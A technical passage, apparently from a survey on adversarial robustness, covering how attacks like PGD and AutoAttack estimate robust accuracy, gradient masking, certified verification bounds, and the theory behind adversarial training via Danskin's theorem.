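Mądry and colleagues compare their position to cryptography, which protects against adversaries with limited computing power. The comparison works only if finding the missed examples takes a lot of computation. For the ε = 0.4 network in the table, Tjeng's solver needed about five seconds per image on average. Exact solvers are far slower on large networks or do not finish, so the comparison is more plausible there.

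### What a limit of 100 steps leaves unfinished

On larger networks, a researcher can at least check whether a search was still improving when it stopped. Liang and colleagues did this for APGD, a version of PGD in the AutoAttack package that stops after 100 steps by default. They raised the limit to 500 steps for 88 CIFAR-10 images and to 1,000 steps for 85 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The default limit was usually too low for APGD to reach its best point, and sometimes even the higher limits were.

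Their own solver, the one that checks for stationarity, is PyGRANSO with constraint-folding (PWCF). PyGRANSO handles constrained problems in general, but it slows down when there are many constraints. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each with its own limits. Constraint-folding replaces a whole group of limits with a single condition:

$$\big\lVert\big(\max\{c_1(x),0\},\ldots,\max\{c_m(x),0\}\big)\big\rVert_2\le 0$$

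Here cᵢ(x) is positive if x breaks limit i, so the condition holds exactly when x is within every limit. The solver stops once both the total violation and an estimate of the distance from stationarity fall below a tolerance, which Liang and colleagues set at 0.01. If it runs out of iterations first, it returns both quantities so the user can decide whether to continue.

The better-converged searches hardly changed robust accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 model with ε = 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1), accuracy was 67.33% after APGD attacks using both cross-entropy and the margin between classes. Adding every example that PWCF found lowered it only to 67.26%. On ImageNet-100, with ε = 0.016, it fell from 45.20% to 45.12%. So a search can stop well short of its highest loss and still give nearly the same robust accuracy. This is probably because most successful attacks cross into the wrong class long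 before the loss stops rising, though both methods may also have missed the same vulnerable images.

The choice of loss made a larger difference. On the CIFAR-10 model, APGD left 69.44% accuracy with cross-entropy and 67.71% with the margin loss. Despite its principled stopping rule, PWCF was a weak attack with cross-entropy, leaving 88.71% accuracy, only about two points below the model's ordinary accuracy of 90.81%. With the margin loss, it left 68.20%.

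### AutoAttack and AttackBench

AutoAttack runs four different attacks to reduce the risk of relying on one. Two are versions of APGD, one of which targets particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen squares of the image and checks the model's output, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The resulting robust accuracy is still an upper bound on the true value, but it is no higher than the bound from any one of the four alone.

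APGD adapts its step size during the search because, as *SDM* (2026) explains, the fixed step in PGD is suboptimal. A search with a fixed step can keep alternating between the same points. If a peak is 0.1 away and each sign step moves by 0.25, the search jumps over the peak, jumps back to where it started, and repeats this until the iterations run out. Smaller steps would help here, whereas more steps of the same size would not. It is less clear how much adaptation helps in practice, since *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that APGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes does worse.

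To compare attacks on equal terms, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Each had at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. Their measure, called optimality, covers a whole range of ε. Let A_a(ε) be the model's accuracy under attack a, and let A_*(ε) be its accuracy when, for each image, the best of all the tested attacks counts. Let ε₀ be the smallest ε at which A_* reaches zero. The optimality of attack a is

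$$\xi_a=\frac{A(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}A_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{A(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}A_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

where A(0) is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the closest adversarial examples that any attack finds are at distances 2, 4 and 8. Then ε₀ = 8, and the area under the best curve is the average distance, 14/3. An attack that finds examples at distances 3, 5 and 8 has an area of 16/3, so its optimality is (8 − 16/3)/(8 − 14/3) = 80%.

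With a limit on the change to each pixel, the two versions of APGD scored 97.6% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative attack, a close relative of PGD, scored 94.6%, and the single-step FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed some closer examples that others found. These scores overstate how close the attacks come to the real optimum, because the reference is only the best attack tested. An example that every attack misses doesn't lower any of the scores.

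APGD's scores also varied with the software used. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, it scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues found that the two used different losses by default. In another comparison, on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in a library that defaulted to five random starts instead of one. The extra starts used up the budget before the attack could try smaller changes. To interpret a robust accuracy figure, readers therefore need to know the loss, the budget, the number of starts and the code, as well as the name of the attack.

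### Gradient masking

Sometimes a search fails because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients are uninformative even though adversarial examples are plentiful. High confidence alone can cause this. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero once the margin, which is the correct class's lead in raw score over the next-highest class, exceeds about 100. The search then has no direction to follow. The gradient of the margin itself does not shrink as confidence grows.

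One test for masking is to remove the limit on the perturbation. If each pixel may take any value, the attacker can replace the image with one that the model assigns to another class, so robust accuracy should be 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied this test to ResNet-20 networks. One of them kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with momentum, which means the attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed for all of those images.

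Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, where the network picks a label partly at random and is rewarded if the label is correct. Against a 250-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the reinforcement-trained network kept 55.8% accuracy, while a network of the same design with ordinary training kept 5.0%. Its accuracy on unattacked images was only about two points lower than the ordinary network's.

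They explain the difference by the gradients that PGD met along its path. In the reinforcement-learning network these were about a sixth as large (0.1 against 0.6), and successive gradients tended to point in slightly opposing directions. Zou and colleagues connect gradient size to attack strength with a bound on how much the loss f can rise in K steps of length at most α:

$$f(x^{K})-f(x^{0})\le\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\lVert g_t\rVert_2+\frac{\beta\alpha^2K}{2}$$

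Here gₜ is the gradient at step t, and β limits how quickly the gradient can change between points. The proof first bounds how much a single step can raise the loss. If the slope stayed constant, a step of length α could raise the loss by at most α‖gₜ‖. Any increase in the slope along the way can add at most βα²/2. Projection onto the perturbation set never lengthens a step, so summing these limits over K steps gives the result. With their step size of 0.3, the first term, α‖gₜ‖, is about 0.18 per step for the ordinary network and 0.03 for the other.

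The distance a search covers also depends on the direction of its steps. If 250 steps of 0.3 all pointed the same way, they would cover a distance of 75, but if they were all perpendicular to one another, they would cover only √250 × 0.3, or about 4.7. The edge of the perturbation set in this experiment was 7 away, so a search with incoherent gradients may never reach it, even when the number and size of its steps look sufficient.

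Both calculations cover only the path that PGD takes, so neither limits the loss elsewhere in the perturbation set. The bound also assumes a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have because their gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. The analysis therefore helps explain why PGD fails, but it cannot show that the network is robust.

Other attacks show that the reinforcement-learning network is less robust than its accuracy under PGD suggests. Zou and colleagues tested it on adversarial examples made on the ordinary network, and its accuracy fell to 8.3%, compared with 48.8% on examples made from its own gradients. At least 40 of those 49 points were therefore due to the search failing to find adversarial examples that existed. Its advantage over the ordinary network also almost disappeared under AutoAttack. It scored 16.7% against 15.4% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 12.0%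 against 11.6% under Square Attack. The ordinary network scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which suggests that the perturbation sets differed, so accuracies under the two attacks are not comparable.

Zou and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training, and some of the benefit appeared to be real. Their network kept 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for ordinary adversarial training. Part of its apparent robustness still came from masking, since its accuracy was 48.6% under PGD but only 22.6% against adversarial examples made on another network.

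Masking can also mislead people who only want to rank models. Each model's measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, so one model may score higher than another only because its adversarial examples are harder to find.

### Checking an attack before reporting its result

Some of these failures are easy to detect. Repeating the attack with a smaller step size, more steps or a different loss should leave robust accuracy almost unchanged. If robust accuracy falls, the original figure was too high. Keeping the best point found during the search also helps, because many implementations return the last point even when an earlier one was better.

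Restarts are worth adding, but a full search from every starting point wastes computation. In one version of their method, Liang and colleagues run ten starts for 20 iterations each and continue only the most promising one, for up to 400 iterations in total. This works well if early progress predicts the final result, but a misleading initial gradient can make early progress a poor predictor.

Plotting the loss at each step shows whether it was still rising when the search stopped. A flat curve suggests that stopping there lost little, but it does not measure robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded 20-step PGD on small networks trained to recognise clothing in the Fashion-MNIST dataset, using 3,000 images that each network classified correctly before the attack. The average loss curves looked alike for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust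 accuracies. The step at which the first error appeared separated the networks better, but it depends on the same search, so it cannot reflect errors that the search fails to find.

The most informative attack to add to PGD is one that does not use the model's own gradients, such as Square Attack or adversarial examples made on another network. These attacks are often weaker than PGD, but if one finds errors that PGD missed, the robust accuracy measured with PGD was too high. If it finds many, the model's gradients are probably misleading.

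### Certified lower bounds

No combination of attacks can show that the remaining images are safe. For that, a verifier has to prove that no allowed change causes an error. The share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy, and together with an attack it brackets the truth:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Papers do not use the term "robust accuracy" consistently. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses it for the share of images that a verifier certifies, so the term can refer to either the upper or the lower bound.

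Complete verifiers, such as the solvers above, can decide every image given enough time. They usually split the problem into cases and rule out whole groups of cases at once, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes. Incomplete verifiers are faster but leave some images undecided. The simplest incomplete method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a range for each unit in a layer and uses those ranges to compute the next layer's.

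A two-unit network shows why IBP can fail on a robust input. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that the correct class leads by

$$1.5-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$$

The two ReLU terms add up to |x|, so the lead never falls below 0.5 and no allowed change causes an error. IBP bounds each term separately between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the lead, even though the two terms cannot both be 1 for the same x.

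A convex relaxation does better because it expresses each unit's bound as a function of x. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, these upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1 for every x, so the method finds the true minimum of 0.5 and certifies the input. In deeper networks, the error from each relaxed unit carries over to later layers, and the bounds become loose.

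In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that a large family of verifiers that relax the network one layer at a time share a limit on how tight such bounds can get. They computed that limit for a range of networks, using more than 22 years of processor time. The first three rows of the table come from their work, on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The last row comes from Tjeng and colleagues, on a network with 107,496 ReLUs, and its entry in the final column uses an earlier relaxation.

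| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact solver with a time limit | Certified by relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD training, ε = 0.1 | 96.67% | 84.14% | 65.63–83.75% | 38.41% |
| MNIST, training for certification, ε = 0.1 | 95.91% | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% |
| MNIST, ordinary training, ε = 0.05 | 97.95% | 46.63% | 5.96–46.63% | 2.05% |
| CIFAR-10, training for certification, ε = 8/255 | 27.07% | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 21.48% |

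For the PGD-trained network, PGD and the relaxation confine robustness to a range 46 points wide. The exact solver, given an hour per image, narrows the range to 18 points. Most of the width probably comes from weak certificates rather than missed attacks, because PGD was off by only one point for the network in the second row, where the solver finished every image. But that network was trained differently, so the question remains open for the PGD-trained one.

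Networks trained for certification have much narrower brackets, but this training often lowers their accuracy. The CIFAR-10 bracket in the last row is only two points wide, but the network classifies barely a quarter of ordinary images correctly.

According to *Cascading Robustness Verification*, common incomplete verifiers still fail to certify some images on PGD-trained models that complete verifiers can certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) also describe adversarially trained networks as hard to verify, and they try to combine the strengths of adversarial and certified training. One part of their objective trains a network's predictions on attacked images to match an adversarially trained teacher's predictions on the originals. The other part lowers the IBP upper bound on the loss.

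In a matched comparison, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over a method that copies the teacher's internal features. The mixed objective does not bound the worst-case loss, so a verifier still has to provide the guarantee after training. The crude IBP bound works better in training than tighter relaxations do. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work for the explanation that tighter bounds make the objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

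## The training gradient when the inner solution is not the maximiser

An inner search that stops short of the maximum can also misdirect training, because the trainer uses the point it returns to update the model. After K steps, the search has produced a perturbed input xᴷ for each example in the batch. Treating each xᴷ as a constant, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss at xᴷ with respect to the parameters θ, averages the gradients over the batch, and moves θ a small distance in the opposite direction.

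But xᴷ depends on θ, since the search followed the gradients of that particular model. The full derivative of the loss at the returned point therefore has a second term:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta,x^{K}(\theta),y)=\nabla_\theta L+\Big(\frac{\partial x^{K}}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x L$$

Programs leave this term out because computing it would mean differentiating through all K steps. With sign steps, the omission usually makes no difference, because a small enough change in θ leaves every sign unchanged and so xᴷ does not move. The program then computes the correct gradient of the loss at the point it found. But the goal of training is to follow the gradient of the worst-case loss, and connecting the two gradients requires a further argument.

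### Danskin's theorem

That argument usually starts from a theorem that J. M. Danskin published in the 1960s. For a single example, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), and φ(θ) for its highest value over the perturbation set. The theorem requires the set S of allowed changes to be compact, which for images means closed and bounded. The loss g must be continuous, and differentiable in θ for every δ, and its gradient ∇_θ g must be continuous in θ and δ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction h:

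$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\to0^{+}}\frac{\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)}{t}=\max_{\delta\in S^{*}(\theta)}h^{\top}\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

where S*(θ) contains every δ at which the loss is highest. The limit uses only positive t, so it gives the slope for moving forwards along h. The slope for moving backwards need not be its negative.

When θ moves by th, the loss at any original maximiser changes by about t·hᵀ∇_θ g. The worst-case loss φ is at least the loss at that maximiser, so φ rises at least as fast as the loss at every original maximiser. The proof then uses compactness and continuity to show that, after a small enough move, the new maximisers lie close to old ones, so φ cannot rise faster than the fastest-rising of these losses.

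If there is only one maximiser δ*, the slope in each direction h is hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ*). The worst-case loss then has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss with δ* held fixed, so the usual training step is correct.

Mądry and colleagues added a corollary that covers any number of maximisers. Under it, if the gradient at one of them is not zero, a small enough step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. To use the corollary on a real network, a trainer needs a loss that is smooth in θ and a search that returns a true maximiser. The corollary itself assumes that the gradient at one maximiser is enough to find a step that lowers the worst-case loss. Each of these three conditions can fail.

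### Kinks in the loss

ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness requirement. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the points where the gradient jumps form a set of measure zero, so training will never land exactly on one.

The inner search can be drawn to kinks in the loss, so the inputs it finds can't be treated as independent of them. A tiny shortfall in loss can then produce a large error in the gradient. Suppose the loss is −|x − θ|, which two ReLUs can compute, with x and θ between −1 and 1. The highest loss is 0 for every θ, so the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ is 0. The maximiser is x = θ, exactly on the kink. A search that stops 0.01 to the right of it returns a loss of −0.01, but the gradient there is 1. If the search stops 0.01 to the left, the loss is the same and the gradient is −1.

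Liang and colleagues give a version of Danskin's theorem that allows kinks. It replaces the ordinary gradient with the Clarke subdifferential, a set of generalised gradients. For the worst-case loss, this set contains all weighted averages of the generalised gradients at the maximisers. But their version requires Clarke regularity, which roughly means that kinks in θ may be shaped like a V but not like an inverted V. The example above breaks this condition, and applying the formula to it would give every slope from −1 to 1, when the true slope is 0. ReLU networks can contain both kinds of kink, so this version does not cover all of them.

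### A stationary point that stalls training

Most people who train models this way know that the inner search does not return a true maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the gradient formula, then acknowledges that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason, although training seems to work well in practice.

Liang and colleagues show how badly an inexact search can go wrong with a network that has one weight θ, one ReLU and a squared loss. The only training example has input 0 and label 0, and the attacker may move the input to any x′ between −1 and 1. The training problem is

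$$\min_\theta\;\max_{-1\le x'\le1}\;\max(\theta x',0)^2$$

At θ = 1, the maximiser is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 would take θ to 0.8 and the worst-case loss to 0.64. But x′ = 0 is also a stationary point, where both the loss and its gradient with respect to θ are zero. A trainer who uses that point leaves θ at 1 and sees a loss of 0, while the worst-case loss remains 1. The stationarity gap at x′ = 0 is also zero, so checking for convergence would not reveal the problem.

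In this example, a gradient search that starts at the original input stays there. From a random start, it has an even chance of moving towards x′ = 1, because the loss rises in that direction for every positive x′ and is flat for every negative one. Mądry and colleagues choose a new random start each time they use a training example, which would keep training from stalling permanently here. About half the updates would leave θ unchanged, and the others would lower the worst-case loss.

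Truncation does less harm than trapping in this example. If the search is heading towards x′ = 1 but stops at 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 instead of 2, so θ moves in the right direction but only a quarter as far.

### One maximiser is not enough

Even an exact search does not rescue the corollary. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the gradient at a true maximiser can point the wrong way, so that a step against it raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. One of them, Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course, gives a counterexample in one line:

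$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{-1\le\delta\le1}\theta\delta=|\theta|$$

At θ = 0, the loss is 0 for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to −0.1. The worst-case loss then rises from 0 to 0.1, because δ = −1 is now the best attack. A smaller learning rate reduces the rise but does not remove it.

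In their proof, Mądry and colleagues take h to be the gradient at the chosen maximiser and correctly show that φ′(θ; h) is positive, so moving along h raises the worst-case loss. They then wrongly infer that moving along −h lowers it. That inference is valid for a differentiable function but can fail for others, such as |θ|, which rises in both directions from zero. A step along −h is sure to lower the worst-case loss only if h has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser, including those the search did not return.

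One could object that θ = 0 is already the minimum of |θ|, so no step could have helped. The failure also occurs where improvement is possible. Let the model have two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and let the attacker have two allowed changes, A and B, with losses

$$g_A=1+\theta_1+2\theta_2,\qquad g_B=1+\theta_1-\theta_2$$

Both losses are 1 when the parameters are zero. The gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −1), and their inner product is −1. The table shows one step from there with a learning rate of 0.1.

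| Step against | New parameters | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at A | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gradient at B | (−0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| One third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's | (−0.1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Using either maximiser alone raises the worst-case loss, while the right combination lowers it.

Exact ties of this kind are rare because, when Danskin's conditions hold, the worst-case loss is differentiable at almost every θ, and wherever it is differentiable, all maximisers give the same gradient. But near-ties cause nearly the same problem. If B's loss starts 0.01 lower in the example, a step against A's gradient lowers the worst-case loss only if the learning rate is below 0.01. Training also tends to create near-ties, because lowering the highest local maximum of the loss eventually brings it level with the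 next highest.

Using random restarts, Mądry and colleagues found clearly separate perturbations of one image with similar losses. Cevher's slides for a seminar on the work of Robey and colleagues show the same pattern. This makes near-ties at the true maximum plausible, but it doesn't establish exact ties.

### Why training may succeed without descent

A training run can succeed even if one of its steps raises the worst-case loss. Suppose the trainer in the two-parameter example starts with A's gradient and then always uses the gradient of the current maximiser. The worst-case loss goes from 1 to 1.1, then 0.9, then 0.7. Three steps along the combined direction also end at 0.7, without the initial rise.

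There is a general reason for this when the loss is convex in θ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a convex form of Danskin's theorem to analyse a simplified Gaussian model, after changing the parameters to make the loss convex. In this form, the gradient v at any single maximiser is a subgradient, meaning that it defines a straight line or plane that touches φ at θ and never rises above it. If θ° is a minimiser of φ, then

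$$\phi(\theta^{\circ})\ge\phi(\theta)+v^{\top}(\theta^{\circ}-\theta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v^{\top}(\theta-\theta^{\circ})\ge\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta^{\circ})$$

Unless θ is already a minimiser, the right-hand side is positive, so a small enough step against v brings θ closer to θ°, even if φ rises. One exact maximiser is therefore enough for progress. Trainers cannot rely on this argument for deep networks, whose loss is not convex in θ, but it helps explain how Cevher can reject the corollary and still remark that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

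### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a training step that uses several maximisers at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the procedure. The program runs M inner searches for each example, usually from different starting points, and computes the batch gradient for each of the M sets of returned points. It then finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of these gradients, scales it to length 1 and steps in the opposite direction.

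The shortest average works because of a simple geometric fact. Let v be that average and vⱼ the gradient from the j-th set of points. Moving from v towards any vⱼ cannot make it shorter, since v is already the shortest, and this implies

$$v^{\top}v_j\ge\lVert v\rVert_2^2\quad\text{for every }j$$

If v is not zero, a small step against it therefore lowers the loss on all M sets. In the two-parameter example, v is (1, 0), the direction in the last row of the table. In Cevher's example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 average to zero, which is correct because no small step lowers the loss at both.

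DDi relaxes the assumption that one maximiser is enough, but it still needs its searches to find maximisers. If all M searches miss the true worst case, the loss at that point can rise. A poor local maximum can also move the average away from the best direction for the true maximum. Each training step needs M searches instead of one.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and that robustness rose faster early in training. The networks used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and no batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs using their mean and spread over the batch. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that PGD still does better on networks with both ReLUs and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why. This is a serious limitation, since many image classifiers use both. PGD's better performance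 on these networks also suggests that the failure of descent is not the main obstacle in ordinary adversarial training.

A later test on text gives further reason for caution. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* applied DDi to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Most of the large apparent gain in robustness came from scaling every step to the same length. The scaling raised the model's average confidence on attacked reviews from 86.16% to 99.91%. This extreme confidence disrupted the attacks' search, much like the gradient masking described earlier.

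Calibration removes most of this effect. The attacker divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy, searches for adversarial reviews on this modified copy, and then tries them on the original model. The table gives accuracy under two standard text attacks, PWWS and DeepWordBug, before and after calibration. Training used fixed-length steps for all the models.

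| Training | Under PWWS, before / after | Under DeepWordBug, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.03% / 21.36% | 59.10% / 21.11% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 64.45% / 25.20% | 67.02% / 25.74% |
| DDi, 3 searches of 3 steps | 61.07% / 23.08% | 66.73% / 22.89% |
| DDi, 3 searches of 5 steps | 55.53% / 31.08% | 61.73% / 32.90% |
| DDi, 3 searches of 7 steps | 40.06% / 31.21% | 44.50% / 30.93% |
| DDi, 5 searches of 7 steps | 31.68% / 29.92% | 34.96% / 31.61% |

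After calibration, DDi with three-step searches was less than two points better than ordinary training. Longer searches helped considerably more, but running five searches instead of three made little difference. With five-step searches, DDi did six or seven points better than PGD, but the spread in its results was almost as large, so this is only weak evidence of a real benefit. Finding better inner solutions seems to have mattered more than finding extra ones, at least on this dataset.

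### The restricted-set reply

Mądry and colleagues anticipated the objection that PGD finds only local maxima. They reply that the corollary applies on a smaller perturbation set S′, chosen so that the returned point is a true maximiser. The usual training step then lowers the worst-case loss for an attacker confined to S′. They argue that if the returned point fools the network, lowering the loss at that point is progress towards a robust model.

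For a smooth loss, a small enough step against a nonzero gradient lowers the loss at the point the inner search returns, whether or not that point is a maximum of any kind. This is a sensible goal, because a network that resists the attacks used in training may also resist similar ones.

A training step at a point other than the true maximiser is not guaranteed to reduce the true worst-case loss. Suppose that the returned point has loss 0.9 − θ, the true maximiser has loss 1 + θ, and θ starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step raises θ to 0.1. The loss at the returned point falls to 0.8, while the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.1. The two losses differed by only 0.1 before the step, so evidence that local maxima have similar losses does not rule this out. A later search from another start might find the higher point and allow training to correct the mistake, but the restricted-set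 argument does not guarantee this.

In the stalled-gradient example, x′ = 0 maximises the loss on the set from −1 to 0. For an attacker confined to that set, the worst-case loss at θ = 1 is zero and the model needs no improvement. The restricted set changes between training steps because it depends on where each search stops. Successive steps can therefore lower different objectives without lowering any fixed one.

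The reply uses the corollary, so it also has the one-maximiser error. If several points in S′ tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the loss at another. Shrinking S′ until the returned point is its only maximiser avoids this, but in the extreme case S′ contains only that point, and the guarantee covers a single input.

Mądry and colleagues also cite the steady fall in loss on adversarial examples during training as evidence that they were reliably solving the min-max problem. But they measured the loss at the points PGD found, which could fall while the true worst-case loss did not. The exact solver's results are better evidence. On the small PGD-trained MNIST network described earlier, true robust accuracy was within one percentage point of accuracy under PGD, so training that network on the points PGD found had also protected it against nearly all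 the others.

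## Convergence guarantees with an inexact inner solution

Convergence theorems for adversarial training usually concern the gradient of Φ(θ), the true worst-case loss averaged over the training examples. A typical theorem bounds the average of ‖∇Φ(θ)‖² over T training steps by a number that shrinks as T grows. If this number is small, training has reached parameters θ at which no small change lowers Φ by much.

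Such parameters need not give a robust model. If every weight is zero in a ten-class network with several layers, no bias terms and a smooth activation function that is zero at zero, all classes get the same score for every input. The loss is then ln 10 ≈ 2.303 on every example, and no attack can change it. The gradient with respect to the weights is also zero, because every term in it contains a factor of zero from another layer. The network therefore satisfies the conclusion of a convergence theorem exactly, even though it classifies no better than chance.

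When the inner search stops early, the trainer follows the gradient at the returned point rather than at the true maximiser, so even a small gradient of Φ is hard to guarantee. A theorem therefore has to relate the two points or bound a different loss.

### A penalty large enough to leave one peak

Sinha and colleagues relate them using the penalised objective. A function is strongly concave with constant μ if it curves downwards in every direction at least as sharply as −μx²/2. Such a function has one peak and no other stationary point where a search could get trapped, and each gradient step of a suitable size shrinks the remaining distance to the peak by a constant factor.

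If the loss is smooth, its upward curvature in the input x is at most some constant L_xx. The penalty λ‖x − x₀‖², where x₀ is the original input, has curvature 2λ everywhere. If λ > L_xx/2, subtracting the penalty from the loss gives a function that is strongly concave in x with constant μ = 2λ − L_xx.

A large λ can make the search easy by ruling out the worst input. The one-dimensional loss used earlier, f(x) = 0.2x + x² − 0.5x³, has curvature 2 − 3x, which reaches 5 at x = −1, so any λ above 2.5 makes the penalised loss concave. With λ = 3, the penalised loss is 0.2x − 2x² − 0.5x³, and its only peak on the interval is at x ≈ 0.049. The original loss there is about 0.012, whereas its true maximum is 1.3, at x = −1, where the penalty lowers it to 1.3 − 3 = −1.7. A model trained with this penalty would be protected against very little.

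A smaller λ allows larger perturbations, but the penalised objective may no longer be strongly concave. Sinha and colleagues first trained an MNIST classifier with λ ≈ 0.37, and the objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. With half that λ, strong concavity failed for over 10% of the images. They acknowledge that for large perturbations their method "becomes a heuristic like other methods".

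Their network had smooth activation functions. With ReLUs, there may be no λ large enough to make the inner objective concave, because the upward curvature at a V-shaped kink is unbounded. For example, |x| − λx² has two peaks, at ±1/(2λ), for every positive λ.

The convergence theorem allows for an inexact inner solution. If the inner search always returns a point whose objective value is within a fixed error of the maximum, the bound on the gradient is the sum of a term that falls as 1/√T and a constant term. The constant term is proportional to the inner error divided by the strong concavity of the inner objective after the penalty is subtracted, so it grows without limit as λ approaches the threshold where that strong concavity vanishes.

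When the inner problem is strongly concave, an accurate search also gives the upper bound on the worst-case average loss described earlier. This bound is more useful than a small gradient because it limits the loss itself. Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term to extend the bound to new data. They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical uses and omit it from the bounds they plot.

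### Wang and colleagues' theorem

Wang and colleagues keep the hard limit on each pixel and drop the penalty. They assume three things:

- The gradients change at a limited rate. When the input moves a distance r, the gradient with respect to θ changes by at most L_θx r. When θ moves a distance r, that gradient changes by at most L_θθ r and the gradient with respect to the input by at most L_xθ r.
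- The loss is strongly concave in the input, with constant μ, across every perturbation set.
- The gradient computed from a random batch has a variance of at most σ².

Let δ now denote the largest stationarity gap at any returned point, let Δ be the initial value of Φ minus its minimum, and let β = L_θθ + L_θx L_xθ/μ. With a learning rate of √(Δ/(Tβσ²)) and at least Δβ/σ² training steps, the theorem is

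$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\Phi(\theta^t)\rVert_2^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

Longer training reduces the first term towards zero. The second term does not depend on T, so only a better inner search can reduce it.

The main step in the proof turns the stationarity gap into a distance. Let x* be the true maximiser and xᴷ the returned point, and write f for the loss at the current θ. Strong concavity implies

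$$\mu\lVert x^*-x^K\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\langle x^*-x^K,\nabla_x f(x^K)\rangle-\langle x^*-x^K,\nabla_x f(x^*)\rangle$$

The first inner product is at most δ by the definition of the stationarity gap, since x* is in the perturbation set. The second is nonnegative, because otherwise a small move from x* towards xᴷ would raise the loss above its maximum. The right-hand side is therefore at most δ, so the returned point lies within √(δ/μ) of the maximiser. The error in the training gradient is then at most L_θx√(δ/μ) by the first assumption.

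The floor appears when this error enters a training step. With learning rate η, the expected change in the worst-case loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(\theta^{t+1})-\Phi(\theta^{t})\big]\;\le\;-\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla\Phi(\theta^t)\rVert_2^2+\eta\,\frac{L_{\theta x}^2\delta}{\mu}+\beta\eta^2\sigma^2$$

The last term comes from the randomness of the batch. Even without it, the bound guarantees progress only while ‖∇Φ‖² is above 2L_θx²δ/μ. Summing the inequality over T steps and rearranging gives the theorem.

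The table shows how much the result depends on μ when L_θx = 5 and δ = 0.01.

| μ | Largest distance from the maximiser | Largest error in the training gradient | Floor on the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 5.00 |

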